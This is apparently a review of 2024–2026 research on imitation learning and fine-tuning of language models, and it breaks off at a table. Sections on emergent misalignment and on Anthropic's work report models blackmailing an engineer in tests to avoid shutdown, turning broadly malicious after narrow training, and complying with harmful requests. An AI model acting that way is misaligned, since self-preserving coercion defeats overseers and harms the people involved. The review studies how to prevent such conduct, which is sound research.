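Broad imitation lowered the scores, while the targeted data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger. Part of the drop may come from format, since the test counts only exact matches and a correct name inside a chatty sentence can score nothing. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and this kind of test. But the results still don't support the claim that the copies had caught up, because the broad data brought no improvement on tests of general knowledge or programming either.

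The copies did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained copy and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one of the paper's examples, a copy's explanation of a machine learning method has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but is completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

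Style can include things that matter for safety. The copies also became less toxic, because they learnt to decline in the way ChatGPT did.

Both papers attribute most of a model's ability to pretraining. LIMA's base model was five times larger than the largest imitation model in the other study, and Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. The papers disagree mainly about how reassuring good scores from human raters are.

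### Is alignment superficial?

Later tests support the hypothesis for style and much less for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and sorted their mistakes by type. About 100 examples fixed most errors of style and format, so the answers could look right at a glance but were still wrong. Reasoning kept improving with more examples, and for Llama 3 8B the number of reasoning errors correlated almost perfectly with the total number of mistakes.

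*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what alignment training had changed and added only that to a base model. This alone made the model safe and non-toxic on the tests used, but it fell short of the fully aligned model on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular myths.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For example, it is unclear whether a model that shows an ability only after 100,000 examples learned that ability in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original definition of the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters and critics can test different claims. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity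 of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. With this definition, researchers can ask how much information they must add to a pretrained model to get good performance, rather than whether the ability was already there.

A thousand examples add very little information compared with pretraining, but they are enough for answering ordinary questions. Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that supervised fine-tuning can either adjust behaviour the model already produces or make possible behaviour it would hardly ever have produced. The hypothesis describes the first case well. It explains little about the second, and it doesn't predict which behaviour a model will adopt when its examples are compatible with several.

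### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by changing the rules of a task after training. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) In their card game, the model must combine the values of four playing cards, using each once, to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

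The other task was navigating city streets by following written directions. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning. From that shared starting point, they continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the changed rules, as the share of games solved for the cards and of single steps taken correctly for navigation:

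| Task | Starting point | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse in every row, and far worse in navigation. Reinforcement learning always helped, but "generalizes" overstates the result in the card game, where the gain was about three points and the model still failed more than four times out of five. The pattern was similar when models trained on routes in New York had to navigate in other cities. Reinforcement learning raised success from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

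Reinforcement learning also benefited from a program that checked each answer, reported whether it was right, and let the model try again. Performance on the changed card rules improved by about half a percentage point when the model had only one attempt, and by six points when it had ten.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning still depended on demonstrations. When they applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checking program couldn't score. But after too much fine-tuning on demonstrations of the old rule, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance on the new one.

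### Two rules, one set of examples

Suppose a hand has a jack, a 7, a 6 and an ace, the ace counts as 1, and the target is 24. If the jack is worth 10, the answer is 10 + 7 + 6 + 1. If it is worth 11, that sum gives 25, and the right answer is (11 + 7 + 6) × 1. A model trained only on games where the prompt gives the jack's value as 10 could learn to read the value from the prompt, or it could learn that a jack is always 10. Both rules reproduce every demonstration exactly, so they have the same behavioural cloning loss, and more games with the same prompt would not distinguish them.

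Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested which rule a model had learnt, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt renamed them, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Models fine-tuned on bare answers scored zero on this test.

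The researchers next ran a "fake environment", in which the prompt asked for the new commands but the game accepted only the old ones, so only a model that ignored its instructions should do well. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but had learnt to ignore a part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

The remedy was to vary it. For each training example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and explained them in the prompt. The fixed rule then no longer fitted the data. They also tried demonstrations that included the reasoning before each move, known as chain of thought. These are the success rates for Qwen on Sokoban:

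| Training | Original puzzles | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Bare answers, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varied commands fixed the problem with instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with both, and combining it with varied commands worked best. This is strong evidence that the failure Chu and colleagues found came largely from the demonstrations rather than the loss function.

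It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning. The demonstrations with reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the models fine-tuned on them still depended on that method. The reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes weak, solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles with Llama. On card games with five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning still beat the best fine-tuned Llama model by 37% to 23%.

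### Longer training and more solutions

Two studies from 2026 moved the dispute from toy games to general reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had risen sharply while scores in other subjects had changed little or fallen, as earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, scores in other subjects often dipped, then rose above those of the base model. Some earlier experiments may therefore have stopped during the dip.

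What the solutions contained also made a large difference. These are scores for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same, with the reasoning removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
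| Mathematics with lower-quality solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

The fourth row is the surprising one, because training on Countdown, a number game that teaches no science, improved the science score by nine points. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up habits such as checking its work and abandoning a bad approach. Weaker models given the same data gained little and mostly wrote longer answers, apparently copying the style of careful reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

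Unwanted behaviour also spread to new subjects. The fine-tuned models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying compliance in their reasoning. The effect was much smaller when the training solutions had no long reasoning. Mathematics problems have nothing to do with harmful requests, so the models seem to have learned a habit of working towards an answer and applied it to requests they should have refused.

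Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons with reinforcement learning gave fine-tuning too little data. Reinforcement learning usually generates several attempts at each mathematics problem (eight in their study), while the fine-tuned model sees one correct solution. Their reinforcement learning run raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on reasoning tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and they then built larger and larger fine-tuning sets to match it.

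Fine-tuning on one solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did worse than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, came close to matching it. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions made fine-tuning perform as well as reinforcement learning, perhaps because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

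To see what the extra data contributed, the researchers had another model label the method used in each solution. It found 138 methods, a few of them very common and most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often on new tasks. This fits LIMA's finding that extra examples of the same kind add little, since the useful additions here were different ways of solving the same problems. As in Lin and colleagues' work, though, most of the best data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

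*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, here for models that handle images, and tries to narrow the gap in generalisation by filtering the fine-tuning examples. Together, these studies largely undermine the claim that fine-tuning can only memorise. In practice, though, reinforcement learning generates varied solutions during training, whereas someone has to build that variety into a set of demonstrations.

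### Narrow examples with broad effects

In the card game, the model learnt a narrower rule than its developers intended, but a model can also learn a much broader one. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this narrow training could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

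These models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open questions. A jailbroken model complies with harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed the models' safeguards. The original design also controlled for intent as a possible cause, since the same faulty code could come from a careless programmer or from one who wants to harm the user.

Later experiments produced the same effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports instead of code. A rank-1 adapter, which makes a very small adjustment to the model's weights, was enough to produce it.

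The leading explanation is that training on insecure code strengthens a malicious persona the model learnt in pretraining, which changes its answers on other subjects too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes this view, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several findings in its favour. Models that researchers had misaligned separately shared nearly the same direction in their internal activations, and strengthening or weakening a single persona-like feature could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour. The 2026 paper also adds a test that earlier work lacked, identifying the persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. This makes it more plausible that the persona causes the misalignment and doesn't just describe it.

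A related explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Anna Soligo and colleagues make this claim in a 2026 paper, "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard". They used a KL penalty to look for ways of fitting the harmful examples without the broader change. The two explanations are compatible, since a ready-made persona would be one reason the broad change is easy to learn.

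In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in the hope of reaching a narrower solution, but found no strong example that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. After the harmful training, the model gave much worse answers to some questions than to others, and its internal activations on a question before that training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. A single malicious persona that answered everything in character would not obviously produce this pattern.

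### Demonstrations that give reasons

If a few bad examples can shift a model's character, good examples might do the same. Anthropic had a practical reason to test this, because its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that didn't cover such situations. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat at the time, while the tests gave the models tools and a task to carry out on their own.

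To fix this, the researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faces a temptation very similar to those in the tests and doesn't give in. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant made the same choices in the new responses but also discussed the ethical reasons for them. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

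| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good choices in similar situations | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times the data | about 1% |

"Reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see, not a hidden chain of thought. To check that dataset size wasn't responsible, the researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results.

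All this training data closely resembled the tests, so a low score might mean only that the model had learnt to recognise them. A second dataset avoided this problem. It consists of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants the model to have. The assistant is never tempted itself and has no tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that were closer to the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

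The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, misaligned behaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

These differences are large, and they are the most direct evidence so far that demonstrations with reasons generalize better than demonstrations without them. But the experiments do not fully isolate the effect of the reasons. An instruction to think carefully about ethics may change a response's tone and thoroughness as well as adding an explanation, and the rewriting step could have improved the answers in several ways at once. A company was also testing its own models, mostly two of its smaller ones, on its own measures. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

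### What fills the gaps

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learnt in pretraining. On this view, Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In one test, the AI behaved considerably worse when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude, as though the training had attached good behaviour to a particular character. Training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Tice and colleagues' experiments with text about AI suggest the same.

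Varied demonstrations reduce the number of rules that fit the data. Suppose the prompt sets the value of a jack at 8 in 100 of 10,000 card games. A model that always treats jacks as 10 might assign the right value a probability of 0.01 in those games, which adds 100 × 4.6, or about 460, to its total loss. A model that uses the value in the prompt avoids this loss. However, a network could also avoid it by keeping the old rule and memorising an exception for 8. Random words presumably worked so well in Sokoban because there were too many combinations to memorise. The variation doesn't have to closely resemble the eventual use. Anthropic's models improved faster on the blackmail-style tests when developers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training, even though the tools were useless for the task.

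Among the rules that still fit the demonstrations, training tends to reach the one that is simplest for the model, which may not be the one a person would call simplest. If a network already represents malicious characters, becoming more like one of them may be easier for it to learn than writing insecure code and changing nothing else. Similarly, if the instructions for a card game never change, learning that a jack is worth 10 is easier than learning to read the instructions.

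This may also be why reasons help. When a transcript shows an assistant declining to blackmail someone, the assistant might not have noticed the opportunity, might avoid blackmail in particular, or might object to coercion generally. If the assistant explains that using private information to coerce a person is wrong, the first two explanations fit much less well, and a general objection to coercion also covers threats that no demonstration mentions.

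## Offline copying compared with training on the model's own outputs, 2024 to 2026

Even well-chosen demonstrations won't cover every situation the model meets. DAgger, a method from 2011, has the expert correct the learner's own mistakes. The main argument for this extra work was that the error from offline copying can grow with the square of the task's length. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of offline copying, works tolerably well in practice, although by that argument it should work very badly for language models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens. A theoretical result from 2024 helps to explain why it works as well as it does.

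### Why a longer task need not be harder to copy

Foster and colleagues measure error per run instead of per step. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at some point in 1% of runs. Even if one disagreement ruins the whole run, the expected damage is at most 1% of the task, which is 1 step out of 100 or 2 steps out of 200, so this limit grows in proportion to the task's length. The older limit held the error rate per step fixed, so the share of runs with a mistake rose with length.

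The learner is trained on the expert's runs, but its mistakes do harm in its own runs. This mismatch makes no difference if the expert always does the same thing in the same state. A run in which the two agree throughout is then equally likely whichever of them is in control, so runs with at least one disagreement are equally common too. The learner may behave terribly after the first disagreement, but the calculation already counts the whole run as a failure.

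The behavioural cloning loss keeps the share of bad runs from rising with length. Minimising it means finding the policy that makes whole demonstrations most probable, and a longer demonstration contains more evidence about which policy produced it. If the learner chooses among N candidate policies using n demonstrations, then with probability 1 − δ

expected shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. With a million candidates, 14,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1% of R. The number of steps appears nowhere else in the formula.

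The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert is realizable, meaning that the learner's model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, there is more to learn in a longer task and the quadratic growth returns.
- The total reward is bounded. If a finished answer earns a single mark of 0 or 1, R is 1 and length drops out entirely. If every step earns a mark, R equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows linearly.
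- The expert never varies. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the shortfall falls only with the square root of n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When every step earns a mark, keeping the shortfall to a fixed number of steps then requires demonstrations in proportion to the square of the length.

Under these assumptions, online training has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues construct a task with only two candidate policies in which no method, online or offline, can do better than the linear growth. The quadratic requirement for a varying expert also applies to both kinds of method.

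Experiments tested the theory on a simulated walking figure, an Atari game and other tasks. The experts were neural networks and the students had the same design, so the first assumption held. The students' shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the run. The results were less clear in a simple language task, closing brackets in the right order, partly because longer strings of brackets need a more complicated policy.

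The kart and Mario experiments of 2011 don't contradict any of this. In neither game could the learner represent its expert exactly.

Foster and colleagues also describe cases where online training should help for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second move can repair any bad first move. An offline learner has to master the pattern, while a learner trained with DAgger can learn just the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it has the same structure as learning to steer a car back onto the road.

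### An expert the student cannot represent

In practice, training on a model's own outputs often beats fine-tuning. Two papers from June 2026 explain this differently, each dropping one of the assumptions above.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, attribute offline copying's disadvantage to experts that the student can't represent. They began with an expert that the student could copy exactly, because both were the same network with different parameter values. To make this expert, they trained a small language model by reinforcement learning until it was good at a task. The student was the same model before that training. They trained the student either by ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's solutions or by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the expert scores every token.

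One task was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and harder competition mathematics. On all three, fine-tuning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster.

The researchers also fine-tuned students on solutions from other sources. For Countdown they used the dataset's own correct solutions, and for GSM8K, solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. These students fell well short of their experts. On Countdown, they also performed worse with numbers larger than those in training.

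This is good evidence that fine-tuning is enough when the expert is closely related to the student. It is weaker evidence about why fine-tuning fails with an outside expert, because the solutions may have differed in other ways, such as how much of the reasoning they showed. The comparison also left out on-policy distillation from the outside experts, so Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that it works better than fine-tuning in that case.

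Their proof concerns tasks with a single step, where errors cannot compound. In a simplified version, an expert solves a problem 99% of the time with a method too hard for the student and 1% of the time with an easier one. The student can use two easy methods, but only the expert's works. In 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that this method never appears, and the student then has to guess. If the student could instead try both methods and ask how likely the expert is to use each, the answers, 1% and 0%, would show which one works. In general, the number of demonstrations needed is inversely proportional to how often the expert does what the student ought to do.

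The block-stacking robot was worse off because the person never stacked slowly. Asking for probabilities wouldn't have helped, since stacking slowly, the only useful option, had a probability of zero.

Online training can also fail when the expert is merely different from the student. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a policy aims at a point on a plane, with some random scatter, and succeeds if it lands above the horizontal axis. The expert aims two units up and two to the left of the origin. A student that can only move its aim up and down copies the expert's height and succeeds 97.7% of the time, as often as the expert. A student that can only aim along the rising diagonal gets closest to the expert by aiming at the origin, where it succeeds half the time. Aiming further up the diagonal would succeed far more often but would move the student away from the expert. The student's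 success therefore depends on whether the differences it can't remove affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained on its outputs. The two models wrote answers of very different lengths, with a total variation distance of at least 0.30 between them, but their accuracy on competition problems differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

### An expert who makes mistakes

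Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, keep an expert that the student can represent but let it slip. At each step the expert does the right thing with probability 1 − q and something else with probability q. The learner has to match the expert without the slips, and in the simplest version it even knows how often they happen and what they look like. For a task of T steps, the number of demonstrations that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to

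(1 − q)^−(T + 2)

With q = 0.05, this factor, which comes from an upper limit, is about 190 for 100 steps and about 31,600 for 200. In the worst case that Sriraman and colleagues construct, the corresponding figures are about 9 and 1,500, so some tasks do become exponentially harder with length. Both calculations leave out constants.

This is roughly because error-free runs become so rare. At a 5% error rate, one run in 169 reaches step 100 without an error, and one in about 28,500 reaches step 200. If an error leads somewhere uninformative, only the error-free runs show what to do near the end. Errors do little harm when they are rare compared with the length of the task. With q = 0.001 and 100 steps, the factor is only 1.1.

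Asking the expert about states the learner itself reaches avoids most of this. The expert still answers wrongly 5% of the time, but those errors no longer determine which state comes next. If each state has a single right action and the errors are spread thinly over many actions, the corresponding factor is about 1.1, whatever the task's length. In the general case, the requirement grows as a power of the length, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

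On-policy distillation does not always work, as experiments by Sriraman and colleagues show. They trained small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out each intermediate step. When the expert's outputs were uncorrupted, most methods worked and models learnt fastest with ordinary fine-tuning, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding. The researchers then gave the expert a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which everything it wrote was random. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation learnt nothing, while those trained with the researchers' own variant of on-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy. The variant differed mainly in having the student always write its most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so that random choices no longer led it into unusual states.

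The two papers disagree on whether on-policy distillation still beats fine-tuning when teacher and student share a design. Sriraman and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that it does, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured no gain. Noise in the teachers used in that earlier work might explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

### Which case human writers fall under

People who write answers for a language model violate nearly every condition of the favourable case. They word the same answer differently on different days, and they make mistakes. They also know things the prompt doesn't include, like the demonstrator who knew which shop each customer used, and no policy given only the prompt can represent that knowledge.

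Foster and colleagues show that a student model that can't represent the expert exactly may still do well, depending on how the gap between them is measured. If the best available student produces whole runs that are distributed almost like the expert's, under a fairly strict measure, the extra error doesn't grow with the length of the run. It can grow if the student only agrees with the expert at most individual steps. Nobody seems to have measured which case applies to a large language model imitating a contractor.

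Mistakes in demonstrations matter much more when the demonstrations are long. InstructGPT's demonstrations for customers' prompts had a median length of 39 tokens. At one slip per hundred tokens, Sriraman and colleagues' factor is about 1.5 for an answer of that length and about 24,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Real writers' mistakes probably do less harm to a learner than this, since writers can revise a draft and a misspelt word seldom ruins the next paragraph. The cloned pilots in the flight simulator even flew more smoothly than the people they copied. But the calculation suggests that OpenAI's short demonstrations were an easy case, and that cloning hours of somebody's work on a computer would be much harder.

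### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's main idea to language models:

1. The student model receives a prompt and writes a complete answer.
2. The teacher model reads the prompt and the student's answer. At every position, it calculates the probability it would have given to each possible next token.
3. The loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, usually as a KL divergence with the student first.
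4. An update makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's, and the loop starts again with new answers.

Suppose the student gave a probability of 0.5 to a token it wrote, and the teacher would have given it 0.01. That token adds ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, to the estimate of the divergence, so training makes it less probable. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the token adds ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.4, and training makes it more probable. The student learns where its own answer went wrong and what the teacher would more likely have written there.

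DAgger and on-policy distillation differ mainly in what the teacher returns and whether the program keeps it. DAgger's expert names one action per state, and the program keeps every reply. In on-policy distillation, the teacher returns a probability for every possible action, and the program normally discards each batch of replies after using it.

The teacher has to be a model because a person can supply the next word of a half-finished answer but can't say that "however" deserves a probability of 0.03 at that point and "but" 0.11. There would also be too much text for people to score. In Zhang and colleagues' Countdown runs, training the student took 3,200 updates on batches of 64, so the teacher scored every token of at least 200,000 answers.

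A good teacher is also hard to pick in advance. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter models into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One teacher raised the student's score on competition problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%.

### A model that has read the answer as its own teacher

Training on a model's own outputs can still use human demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as student and teacher. The student receives only the prompt, while the teacher also receives the demonstration and a request to answer in its own way. The student generates an answer, the teacher scores its tokens, and training moves the student towards the teacher. The demonstrator only has to write one answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

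The method depends on the model judging answers better after it reads a good one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the task of choosing the right command for a piece of software. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% right by itself and 100% after reading the demonstration. Since the model could have been repeating the answer it had read, the researchers checked 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning sound in all of them.

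They then compared self-distillation with fine-tuning. One test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. Another used medical questions and Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the disasters, every detail right | 0% | 80% | 89% |
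| Indirect questions about the disasters | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| Medical questions | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming any disaster. The medical result shows how ordinary fine-tuning can do damage. The demonstrations contained no long reasoning, so the model learnt to reason less. Its average response fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, but fell only to 4,180 with self-distillation.

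A student fine-tuned on answers the teacher had written did better than one fine-tuned on the original demonstrations, but worse than one trained by self-distillation. So the gain from self-distillation came partly from training on the student's own outputs, not only from the quality of the teacher. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found no such benefit with a teacher from the same family. The results may differ because this teacher has read the demonstration and the student hasn't, so the student may be unable to represent what the teacher does.

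That difference is also the method's most worrying feature, because the student may learn to answer as confidently as the teacher without having the teacher's evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues report a small symptom of this, in which students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this, but they call the fix a heuristic and don't report whether the students also became overconfident.

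The method did worse than fine-tuning on a model of 3 billion parameters, which learnt too little from reading a demonstration. Its advantage on science questions was four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion. Training took about four times as long. The method was also poor at making deep changes to a model's habits, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. Other models wrote much of the training material, including GPT-4o for the science questions, so the results may not apply to material written by contractors.

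### Losing old skills while learning new ones

Fine-tuning on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, software commands and medical questions in turn. With fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept earlier skills while learning later ones. Fine-tuning also caused a substantial decline on six general tests, while self-distillation caused no significant decline, though the researchers say some forgetting remains.

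Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that forgetting depends on the source of the training text rather than on whether training is offline or online. While training models on GSM8K, they tracked scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning on the related expert's solutions lowered MMLU scores by at most half a point, about the same as on-policy distillation. Fine-tuning on the outside expert's solutions lowered them by more than two points, though only the source of the text differed between the two fine-tuning runs.

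Forgetting may therefore depend mostly on how far the training text is from what the model would have written. Training on a demonstration in an unfamiliar style raises the probability of many tokens that the model had rated unlikely, including ones unrelated to the task. Shenfeld and colleagues' measurements fit this. On the software task, fine-tuning moved the model to a KL divergence of 1.26 from its starting point, while the teacher, which had been given the demonstration, was only 0.68 away and got every answer right. Human demonstrations are usually further from what the model would write than its own outputs are, so training on them would cause more forgetting even when the demonstrations are good.

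### Getting a reward or a comparison out of a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning offers another way to train on the model's own outputs when only demonstrations are available. Zeng and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice, made by someone who could have written other things. They assume that the writer chooses each answer with a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) × e^(reward/β)

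where π₀ is a default policy, such as the model before training, and β sets how strongly the reward matters. Learning then means finding the reward that makes the demonstrated choices most probable. Suppose π₀ gives the demonstrated answer 0.2 and the only alternative 0.8. If β is 1 and the demonstrated answer earns two points more, its probability rises to about 0.65.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so fitting this formula raises the reward of the demonstrated answer and lowers the reward of the answers the current policy tends to write. Cloning has no step that penalises complete answers the model has written. Once learnt, the reward can score new outputs, so reinforcement learning can continue without further help from the person who wrote the demonstrations.

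Zeng and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a known and complete list of alternatives, and nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt. A program has to use samples instead. The reward can also be badly wrong about answers that nobody demonstrated. Shenfeld and colleagues write that such methods have been practical mainly where researchers could justify strong assumptions about the reward.

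They see self-distillation as a way round this, since it also maximises a reward but doesn't require a separate reward model. The reward for each token is the natural logarithm of its probability after the model reads the demonstration, minus the natural logarithm of its probability before. If a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its reward is 1.39, and if it falls from 0.3 to 0.03, its reward is -2.30. This works only to the extent that a model that has read the demonstration behaves like the best attainable policy.

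In 2024, Zixiang Chen and colleagues published a self-play method that turns each demonstration into a comparison. The current model answers every prompt in a fine-tuning dataset, and training teaches the next version to favour the demonstration over that answer. Each response's score is the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the next version than under the current one, and the loss has the same form as for a preference model. If the demonstration becomes twice as probable and the model's own answer half as probable, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, ignoring a scaling constant. The new version then answers the prompts again, and the process repeats.

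This method treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the rejected one, so it provides the rejected answers that plain cloning lacks without any labeller comparing answers. It relies on the demonstration always being better. That was reasonable for early chat models, but WebGPT's selected answers already beat the contractors' own more often than not, and for a model that good, many of these automatic comparisons would favour the worse answer. Training also stops improving the model once its answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrations, which is the same limit that Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method had.

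### Correcting a web agent's failures

Longer tasks should benefit most from training on the learner's own states. In October 2026, Ishmam and Marino tested this in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* on agents that do tasks in a web browser, such as buying several products and reporting the confirmation codes. A task can take tens of steps. Because web pages are long, the agent sees only the latest one in full and relies on its earlier responses, including its notes, to remember the rest.

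The teacher was GPT-5.5, a closed model that returns text but no token probabilities, so ordinary on-policy distillation was impossible. The student first learned to imitate the teacher's successful runs, then attempted the training tasks. For every failure, the teacher found the step where the run first went wrong and rewrote the student's reasoning, notes and actions from there, working from the pages the student had seen. Correcting only the actions, as DAgger does, would have left in place the faulty note that led to a wrong click, and the agent would have read that note again later.

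| Training of Qwen 3.5 4B | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
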